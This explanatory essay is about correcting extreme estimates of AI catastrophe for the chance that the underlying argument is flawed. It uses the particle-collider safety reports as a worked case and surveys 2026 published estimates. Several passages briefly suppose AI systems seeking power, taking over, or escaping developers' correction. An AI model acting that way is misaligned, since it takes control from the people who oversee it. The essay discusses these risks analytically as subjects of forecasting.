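# Why model uncertainty pulls extreme estimates of AI catastrophe toward moderate values

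## How the correction for a flawed argument works

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably permanent disaster, caused by artificial intelligence. Researchers, company heads and forecasters now often estimate its probability, informally called p(doom). This estimate is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly one person expects the event, given what that person knows. Nobody can check it against past cases, because there are none, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers, there is no standard method for calculating it. People also define the catastrophe differently. Some mean only extinction, while others include a collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

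A large 2023 survey of AI researchers used more precise wording than most. It asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

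The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities can be "nothing more than guesses", and that a policymaker who acts on one owes the public an explanation of where it came from. Many estimates do come with an explanation, and extreme estimates depend most on theirs. Few people arrive at one in a million, or at 99.99%, without an argument that seems to leave almost no room for the other outcome. But the argument may contain a mistake. Probability theory has a simple rule for taking that into account, and the result depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were wrong, which people seldom state.

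### From a report's number to one's own

Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a reader who simply adopts this figure is being naïve. The figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the chance that the argument has a hidden flaw is surely greater than one in a billion.

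Greater care by the authors would not eliminate the possibility that their argument is flawed. They can guard against an error in one part of it, for instance by reaching the same result a second way, but guarding against an error in the whole argument would require another argument from outside it, which might also be flawed.

X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The sign ¬ means "not", and a vertical bar means "given that". The figure in the report is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

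The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as sound when all its premises are true and their truth makes a false conclusion impossible. Ord and colleagues use a looser standard. The calculations have to be right, but the theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, although physicists have since replaced it. The conclusion of such an argument is also a probability, so a sound argument that a catastrophe has a 1% chance is compatible with the catastrophe happening.

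Catastrophe can come about with the argument sound or with the argument unsound. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add. The chance that the argument is sound and catastrophe happens is P(A) times P(X|A). The chance that the argument is unsound and catastrophe happens all the same is P(¬A) times P(X|¬A). Together:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

This holds for any event and any argument, and people can disagree only about the values that go into it. Shorter symbols make it easier to handle. Let m be the reported estimate, P(X|A). Let q be the flaw chance, P(¬A), so that P(A) is 1−q. Let f be the fallback probability, P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Then:

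corrected estimate = (1−q)m + qf

Suppose there are 1,000 equally convincing arguments, each for a 77% chance of a different catastrophe, and 100 of them are flawed. We would expect 693 of the 900 catastrophes with sound arguments to happen. If the fallback probability is 10%, we would also expect 10 of the other 100 to happen. That makes 703 in 1,000, or about 70%.

The correction can move very low estimates much further. For the one-in-a-billion report, Ord and colleagues suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, which seems low given measured error rates in science, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if there is one. The corrected estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and about 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if a report rules out catastrophe entirely, so that m is zero, the corrected estimate is still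 qf.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 times the reported one in a billion plus 0.1 times the corrected one in a million, or about one in ten million. So even a reader who thinks their approach is probably mistaken should arrive at an estimate about a hundred times higher than the report's.

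### Floor, ceiling and the room between them

The corrected estimate rises with m, so it is lowest when m is 0 and highest when m is 1. Setting m to 0 leaves only qf, the floor, which Ord and colleagues write as the inequality P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A)P(¬A). Setting m to 1 gives the ceiling, 1−q+qf, or equivalently 1−q(1−f). The same ceiling follows from humanity's chance of survival, which must be at least q(1−f), the chance that the argument is unsound and humanity survives.

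The ceiling minus the floor is 1−q, so the width of the range depends only on the flaw chance q, while the fallback probability f determines where the range sits. A 10% flaw chance therefore allows a range 90 points wide. If the fallback probability is also 10%, the range runs from 1% to 91%, so someone who says 2% and someone who says 90% can agree on both q and f. With the same fallback probability, even a reader who thinks an argument is as likely to be flawed as sound has a range 50 points wide, from 5% to 55%. A 10% flaw chance rules out only the most extreme estimates and doesn't require everyone to settle near the middle, though people sometimes invoke uncertainty as if it did.

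The bounds are perhaps more useful in reverse, for checking what else a person with an extreme estimate must believe. If someone still estimates 99.99% after allowing for error, q(1−f) can be at most 0.01%, so with f at 10% the chance of a flaw cannot exceed about 1 in 9,000. If someone still estimates 0.00002%, or one in five million, and the chance of a flaw is 10%, f can be at most one in 500,000. This person needs a reason, separate from the main argument, to think the catastrophe extremely unlikely even if that argument fails, and there may well be one.

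A second argument can help by lowering the chance that no sound argument supports the conclusion. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and with f at 10% the floor drops from 1% to 0.1%. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent, but arguments about AI often share premises, and a false shared premise would make both fail.

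### Which way doubt moves an estimate

The shift is the corrected estimate minus the reported one:

(1−q)m + qf − m = q(f−m)

Doubt about the argument raises the estimate if f is above m and lowers it if f is below m. Nothing else affects the direction. The estimate moves a fraction q of the distance from m to f, where q is the chance that the argument is flawed. A 10% chance of a flaw moves it a tenth of the way, and complete disbelief in the argument moves it all the way to f, which is the furthest it can go.

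Doubt about an argument that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion should raise the estimate, because practically any value of f, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is higher than that. Ord and colleagues accept that in an arbitrary case, a flawed argument could have put the probability too high or too low, so doubt about it should widen the uncertainty without moving the estimate in either direction.

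Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, answers the same objection for a very high probability. An election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and the reader knows nothing else about the race. The objection is that a bug in the model could just as easily have hidden an even higher chance. Alexander replies that the reader started from a prior, the probability held before seeing the model, and moved away from it only because of the model's evidence. Any doubt about the model weakens that evidence, so the reader's estimate should move back toward the prior. As a check, Alexander imagines a madman who gets the same figure from a hallucinated angel. Nobody would adopt that figure on the grounds that it might as easily be too low as too high.

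That example uses a prior of 50%, though according to a footnote, incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. With a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, the incumbent's corrected chance of winning is 99.5% if the prior is 50% and 99.9% if it is 90%. The challenger's chance is therefore five times higher under the 50% prior, at 0.5% rather than 0.1%.

The fallback does not have to be near 50%. Alexander's other example is Bob, who enters a lottery with a billion players. The reader may have misunderstood how the lottery works, or somebody may have rigged it. But there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so f is one in a billion, the same as m, and the correction is zero. However, the commissioner might declare everyone a winner, and if the chance of that is above one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning.

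If the fallback f is the prior, the floor qf is q times the prior. An argument that a reader trusts to 99% can therefore cut the probability of an event by a factor of at most 100, however small a probability the argument gives.

### Four estimates and three fallbacks

The table applies the correction to four reported estimates of AI catastrophe, assuming a 10% chance that each argument is flawed. Published estimates span about as wide a range.

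| Reported estimate (m) | Corrected, f = 10% | Corrected, f = 50% | Corrected, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 9.1% |
| 77% | 70.3% | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| 99.99% | 91.0% | 95.0% | 90.1% |

With f at 10%, the lowest estimate rises to about 1% and the highest falls to about 91%. The 10% estimate stays the same only because it equals f. It would rise to 14% if f were 50%, and fall to 9.1% if f were 1%.

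The choice of f affects the top and bottom rows very differently. A near-certain estimate falls to between 90% and 95% whichever fallback one picks. A near-zero estimate rises to 0.1% or 5% depending on the fallback, a fiftyfold difference, because the floor is proportional to f. Criticising a reported 99.99% therefore takes little more than a believable flaw chance, while criticising a reported 0.00002% also requires defending a value of f.

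It is hard to defend any particular value of f, the chance of catastrophe if a given argument fails. The 10% in the table is an illustration. It lies between the median and the mean of the AI researchers' answers, and it was also the median answer when Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. The match adds little support for 10%, because Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect published polls, among other things. Any survey is also a problematic source for f, because f applies only if the argument fails, and some respondents may have had that argument in mind when they answered.

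Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to assuming a probability such as 1% without arguing for it. Thorstad thinks longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's far future, habitually answer critics by giving a bold claim a modest-sounding probability, then arguing that the enormous stakes make even that probability important. But people could make countless bold claims about the future, and most of them exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad would put less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ on a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever. By this standard, f is close to zero by default, and anyone who wants a higher value has to argue for it. If nobody succeeds, the floor falls too, and the correction barely changes a very low estimate of AI catastrophe.

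Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people criticized, replied that the 1% was only illustrative and that the carol example is far less credible than the claim in dispute. That seems fair, since people have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe and nobody has done so for the carols. But we still can't tell from a described mechanism whether f is 10% or 0.1%.

The fallback, f, may also differ from row to row, which the table doesn't account for. If an argument for safety fails, the arguments for danger still stand and f may be fairly high, whereas the failure of an argument for doom weakens the case for danger, so f may be lower. The correction suits only estimates that don't already allow for error. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", and correcting a forecast of the second kind counts the same doubt twice.

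### How the two ends mirror each other

Ord and colleagues focus on very low estimates only because they wrote about dangers that experts call very unlikely. They note in passing that the situation is "symmetric with regard to extremely high estimates", where doubt about the argument lowers the probability.

The same formula corrects the chance of survival. The reported chance of survival is 1−m, the fallback chance is 1−f, and the corrected chance is (1−q)(1−m) + q(1−f). If q and f are again 10%, the correction to the low estimate raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.00002% to 1%, multiplying it by about 50,000. The correction to the high estimate raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to about 9%, multiplying it by about 900. The second multiplier is smaller because a 99.99% chance of catastrophe is a less extreme estimate than 0.00002%. For an equally extreme high estimate of 99.99998%,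 the correction would multiply the chance of survival by about 450,000.

The low estimate rises by one percentage point and the high one falls by nine, because f, at 10%, is much closer to zero than to 100%. The two changes would be equal only if f were 50%. Percentage points understate the importance of the change at the low end, where a risk of one in five million, which one could reasonably ignore, becomes one in a hundred. It is less clear that a fall from 99.99% to 91% should change anyone's plans, although it raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 9%, which is high enough that people might work to increase it.

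The correction matters less for estimates that aren't close to 0% or 100%. Ord and colleagues note that the same small error term can double an estimate of 0.001% but only raise 10% to 10.001%. An argument about AI is probably much more likely to be flawed than the arguments they had in mind, so a middling estimate can move by several points, as the 77% estimate does, but it keeps its order of magnitude.

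### A failed argument can still have a true conclusion

It is a fallacy to infer that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is flawed. For the same reason, f is not simply 1 − m. Finding a fatal flaw in an argument for a 99.99% chance of catastrophe removes one reason to expect catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the chance is 0.01%. Readers then have to rely on whatever other grounds they have for an estimate.

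*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* is a forum post that partly defends high estimates. It describes someone whose model gives a 99% chance of human extinction or a takeover by AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the board), and who ends up at 90% after allowing for error. This person thinks the model is "almost certainly wrong", but that most ways of being wrong would leave humanity no safer, much as a head of software security who thinks a system is insecure can take no comfort from not fully understanding it. So q, the chance of a flaw, is close to 1, and f, the fallback estimate, is around 90%. A 10% chance of a flaw with a fallback of 9% would also give 90%. Showing that the model is even less reliable than its owner thought would lower the estimate if the fallback is 9%, but would hardly change it if the fallback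 is 90%.

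## The particle collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues worked out the correction in 2008 to address the worry that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was preparing to run the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of particles collide at almost the speed of light. The same worry had come up in 1999 over a smaller machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had therefore been writing safety reports for nearly a decade, and critics had found mistakes in some of them.

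### The fears and the first replies

People mainly feared three outcomes. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might make empty space drop into a lower-energy state, which some physicists think is possible, and the change would then spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter, and this could continue until the whole Earth was converted.

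In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) traces the strangelet scare to an attempt at reassurance. A reader had written to *Scientific American* about black holes at RHIC. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible there, but that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". After the press took up the question, Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report.

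*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relies mainly on theory. For a strangelet disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter and have a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The physicists thought each of these unlikely. They also used evidence from cosmic rays, natural particles that have been colliding at high energies for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe from which their effects would have reached us, and none has changed the state of empty space. RHIC would add about 2×10¹¹ collisions, so the physicists put the chance that it would change the state of empty space at no more than 2×10⁻³⁶.

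*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz 1999), written at CERN, used the rarity of supernovae to limit the chance that RHIC would produce a dangerous strangelet. Cosmic rays would also make such strangelets in space, and some would end up inside stars and destroy them in something like a supernova. Supernovae are rare, so dangerous strangelets must be rare too. The paper put the chance at no more than one in 50 million over RHIC's planned ten years and concluded that, "beyond reasonable doubt", RHIC would not endanger the planet.

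Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* showed that both groups had misjudged their own numbers. The CERN physicists wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although their own figure of one in 50 million per decade implies one expected catastrophe over that time. The Brookhaven group had described a limit of one in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group dropped such descriptions and wrote that it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

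These figures were upper limits, so the risk could have been lower than one in 50 million. Kent accepts that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. In that case, the corrected estimate comes entirely from the floor, qf.

### A conclusion that outlived its arguments

The argument that black holes posed no danger changed several times. In 1999 the Brookhaven group calculated that RHIC's collisions were far too weak to make one, and called a machine strong enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream". Two years later Steven Giddings and other theorists worked out that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling them out.

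In 2003 a CERN study group accepted that the LHC would make black holes if the new theory was right, but argued that they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this radiation, though physicists had long taken it for granted. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish it, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN still needed another argument, and in 2008 Giddings and the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano supplied one based on dense stars.

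Johnson sees a pattern of "retreat and refortification", in which physicists quietly gave up each argument and defended the next with equal conviction. This is good evidence that q, the chance that an argument was flawed, was higher than the physicists supposed, since one argument that experts considered beyond refinement lasted only two years. It is much weaker evidence that f, the fallback probability of disaster if an argument was flawed, was high, because none of the flaws people found revealed a likely route to disaster.

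The Earth's survival since then is also weak evidence about who was right, because survival was by far the most likely outcome whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how reliable such an argument is, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular case. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, it includes the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and a decision about whether the pull of other planets can be left out. The calculation then turns the model into a number. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, the chance that the argument is sound is:

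P(T,M,C) = P(T)P(M|T)P(C)

The chance that the model is adequate depends on the theory, because a model built on a bad theory will probably be bad too. The chance that the calculation is correct is independent, because someone can do the sums correctly even if the physics is wrong. Suppose the theory and the calculation are each 99.9% likely to be right, and the model is 99% likely to be adequate. The argument is then 98.8% likely to be sound, which makes q about 1.2%. Most of that comes from the model, so checking the arithmetic again would hardly reduce q.

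Theories, models and calculations have each failed in well-known cases. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

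Castle Bravo is perhaps the most relevant of these to the colliders, since experts in a hard science made the mistake while knowing that the stakes were high. But Ord was more worried about flaws in theory. In an earlier blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord pointed out that physicists of the late nineteenth century would have given lasers no chance of existing. Those physicists had strong evidence for their theory, whereas the builders of the LHC were spending more than 3 billion euros because they knew that their theory was incomplete.

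The RHIC reports also had a flaw in their model. They treated the Earth's survival as evidence that cosmic-ray collisions are harmless, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. They corrected for the flaw using the age of the Earth relative to other planets and got an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year, so the reports' conclusion still held.

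### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues looked for data on q in several places, including retractions, where a journal withdraws a paper it has published. Cokol and colleagues had found in 2007 that journals retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. They estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for serious problems that somebody notices, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But about 38% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for misconduct, and physicists may make fewer errors than biomedical researchers.

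To estimate how often people make calculation errors, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where the arithmetic is simple and staff have strong reasons to get it right. In a typical study, errors affected about 5% of the drug doses given, and 15–40% of those errors were in the size of the dose, so about 1–2% of doses were the wrong size. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were better by many orders of magnitude, and suggested a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

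None of these figures measures q, the chance that a collider safety report is wrong. A rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion, and a dosing error is very different from a mistaken theory of gravity. But the argument only requires q to be much larger than the risks in the reports, and a value near one in a billion is hard to reconcile with these data. The CERN paper on strangelets takes about 30 steps to reach its limit on the annual risk. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit.

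The example in which one in a billion becomes about one in a million sets q at 0.1%, the bottom of the modelled retraction range. If q were 1%, the top of the range, the result would be about one in 100,000. Making the report's figure smaller has almost no effect. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ lowers the one-in-a-million result by about 0.1%.

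Bias could raise q further. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who wrote about RHIC in 2000, thought many colleagues cared more about the public effect of what they said than about complete objectivity. Ord and colleagues recommend Calogero's remedy, in which one team tries to assess the risk fairly, another tries to show that it is real, and each criticises the other's work.

### Several arguments instead of one

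Checking an argument more carefully lowers q, but a second argument that doesn't depend on the first can lower it much faster. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the collider would not destroy the Earth. First, they argued that black holes this small would decay almost at once, as several different physical theories imply. Second, they argued that any that did not decay would keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here. Third, they argued that black holes that neither decay nor keep a charge might pass straight through the Earth when cosmic rays make them, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed such stars too, and astronomers can see very old ones.

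*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by CERN's safety group, also argues that any black holes would be expected to decay, and adds evidence from astronomy that they would be safe even if they didn't. If each of three independent arguments had a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a thousand. Three such arguments could therefore provide as much protection as one that was 99.9% reliable.

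But the arguments were not fully independent. Kent points out that the limits drawn from astronomy also rest on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake that defeats the theoretical case may defeat the astronomical one as well. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and one percentage point of that comes from a shared assumption that would defeat all three if it were wrong. The chance that all three fail is then just over 1%, more than ten times what it would be if they were independent.

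A single wrong assumption could invalidate the limit on strangelet risk drawn from supernovae. Jaffe and colleagues note that the limit fails if strangelets are unstable but last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second. Such strangelets would decay in space before reaching a star, yet might survive long enough at RHIC to cause a disaster. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had conceded that somebody can always invent a hypothesis to defeat such an argument, though they thought it would have to be very contrived.

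The reply from Jaffe and colleagues concerns f. They argue that the hypotheses that would invalidate the astronomical limits would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Accepting one of these hypotheses would remove a piece of evidence for safety, but a disaster would still require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last, their charge to be negative and the collider to make them.

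How small f has to be depends on how much risk one accepts. Ord and colleagues suppose that the LHC would be acceptable if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths (the number of people killed multiplied by the probability). With 6.5 billion people alive, its chance of destroying the Earth could be at most about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case was one in 10,000, f had to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume f was that low without a substantial argument. The physicists' list of unlikely conditions a disaster would require was at least the beginnings of such an argument, but they had offered it as proof of safety and had not asked how much of it would still hold if part of it failed.

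### Whether the correction proves too much

If an imperfect proof of safety is enough to put a floor under the LHC's risk estimate, every new machine should seemingly have one too. Even dropping a pencil would qualify, since nobody can prove with certainty that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which it would, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The two risks cancel, so they give no reason to hold on to the pencil. This answer applies less easily to the colliders, because people had described mechanisms by which running them could be worse than leaving them off.

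Another form of the objection is that some tiny probabilities are plainly justified. A lottery ticket can have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of winning, and Kent cites a similar estimate for the annual chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth. The correction allows for both. As with Bob's ticket, f for a lottery can be as small as m. For asteroids, the geological record limits f, because it shows that such impacts have not happened every thousand years, even if the astronomers' model is wrong. If the model has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the record would still limit the annual risk to one in ten million in that case, the corrected estimate rises only from 1 in 100 million to about 1.09 in 100 million.

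Frequencies also help estimate q. A model that predicts large impacts also predicts small ones, which are much more common, so astronomers can check those predictions against the impacts that have occurred. A collider report makes no such prediction about smaller disasters of the same kind.

Alexander's essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, started a similar dispute in 2010. Some readers worried that people would use a general fear of overconfidence to dismiss any small number without finding a flaw in it. Readers argued that someone who has studied a criminal case closely may be right to give a probability of 0.1% where someone who has read about it for a few minutes should give 10% or 30%. They also argued that somebody with a calculator could probably sort a thousand odd numbers into primes and non-primes with at most one mistake. Alexander replied that in a recent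 self-test, two of ten answers given with 96% confidence had been wrong.

Both points seem right, but they concern different kinds of question. Checking a thousand answers about primes shows how far to trust the next one, but nobody has a comparable record of past judgments about whether a new kind of machine will destroy the world.

The same debate produced a test of whether people believe the tiny probabilities they state. Suppose a perfectly reliable source tells the LHC's director, the night before it starts, that humanity will die the next day, but not how. As a rough guess, an unforeseeable disaster on that scale, such as an undetected asteroid, might happen once in 300 million days. A director who believed the risk from the collider was 10⁻⁴⁰ would expect the cause to be something like an asteroid and see no point in a delay. Most people would want the machine left off, which suggests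 they don't really believe the number.

### Where AI differs

Much of a collider report's reliability comes from equations that other physicists can rework. Arguments about AI catastrophe are mostly informal and rest on premises such as whether capable systems will seek power, or whether developers will notice in time if they do. These arguments involve little calculation, so nearly all of q comes from the theory and the model, where mistakes are hardest to find. Retraction rates don't help much in estimating q either, because many of these arguments appear in essays and forum posts rather than journals.

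*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on, and people who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgement. The paper also rejects the comparison with trivial risks like the pencil, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is true of most published figures, though not all.

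Independent arguments for safety are harder to find for AI. Cosmic rays had been causing collisions similar to the LHC's for billions of years, but there is no comparable natural evidence about machines more capable than people. Arguments for AI safety also tend to share assumptions. One person may expect developers to correct a dangerous system through further training, and another may expect them to switch it off, but both assume that the developers will recognise the danger while they can still act.

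The value of f therefore matters more for AI than for the LHC. At the LHC, with q at one in 10,000, raising f from 1% to 10% would raise the floor from one in a million to one in 100,000. For an argument about AI with a 30% chance of being flawed, the same change would raise the floor from 0.3% to 3%.

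## Where published estimates of AI catastrophe sit in 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned and, in a post on X, accused both AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The controversy grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote in a reply quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade".

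Journalists then collected other people's numbers. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gathered most of those in the table.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Time limit | When given | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | "Coming decades" | October 2026 | Only in some versions |
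| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 2025 | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | About 20% | Undefined "doom" | None | Undated | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer, formerly at Meta | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Undefined "doom" | None | April 2026 | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Undefined "doom" | None | Undated | Not stated |

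Only Hubinger gave both a definite event and a definite deadline, and commentators soon misreported even that estimate. Shendruk criticised it but gave the deadline as 2030, about six years too early. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), attributed the 10% figure to Coxon. Coxon had written about extinction by the end of this decade, which may explain Shendruk's mistake. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects that five-year scenario. A reader could agree with Marcus about 2030 and still accept Hubinger's 10%, provided most of the danger comes after 2030.

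### Hinton's guess

Hinton has used the range 10–20% for several different events. In the *Guardian* article *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), it was the chance of human extinction within three decades. In *Fortune*'s *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, it was the chance that AI systems "take over", with no deadline, and people might survive a takeover. In another *Fortune* article, it was the chance that AI wipes out humanity if somebody develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the chance of anyone developing superintelligence were 50%, this version would contribute 5–10% to the overall risk. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton gives 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years.

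The range has also stayed the same while Hinton's expectations about timing have changed. In September 2026 he told the BBC that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less. If the danger arrives sooner, the chance of extinction by any fixed date should normally rise, so Hinton evidently doesn't derive the range from a timeline.

Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN in August 2026 that "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he wasn't predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and he pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

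But Hinton also told the BBC that it would be silly to say 1%, moments after saying that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. If every number is a guess, it is hard to see what rules out 1%. He was more careful in the broadcast interview that Fortune reported on, where he said that the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1% and very likely below 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. The upper bound is easier to defend than the lower one. With a fallback probability of 10%, a chance of just over 1% that the underlying argument is flawed is enough to bring an estimate of 100% below 99%, but raising an estimate of zero to 1% takes a 10% chance of a flaw.

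Hinton's range also seems to allow for error already. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he said that he personally put the risk above 50%, and that he arrived at 10–20% by taking other people's opinions into account. The range is therefore an all-things-considered estimate, and the correction doesn't apply to it.

### Different events and different deadlines

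Some of these estimates can be compared because some of the events include others. Extinction within ten years is a case of extinction, and extinction is a kind of AI catastrophe, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate must also put AI catastrophe, with no deadline, above 10%. But a high estimate of catastrophe doesn't imply a high estimate of extinction within ten years. Amodei could give a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and only a 1% chance of extinction by 2036, so the larger number doesn't show that Amodei is more pessimistic than Hubinger.

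Converting these estimates to the same deadline requires knowing how the risk is spread over time. If the risk were the same every year, 10–20% over three decades would be about 3.5–7% per decade, which is less than Hubinger's estimate, and 20% over two decades would be about 10.6% per decade, which is close to it. But a constant rate is a poor assumption for AI, because the danger depends on systems that nobody has built yet. Most of the risk could fall in a single decade, and people disagree about which decade that would be.

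An estimate can depend as much on which event is being estimated as on who is estimating it. In a 2023 essay, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 20%, and the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only the 46%, beside Musk's 10–30% and Hinton's 10–20%, as if all three were estimates of the same event, though it does warn that many experts leave out the timeframe and that definitions of doom vary. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, attaches a similar warning to its own list.

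Christiano joined OpenAI's board the week Coxon resigned and wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". This statement is compatible with almost any overall estimate, even though it sounds more alarming than 20%, because it leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence that way.

### LeCun's two comparisons

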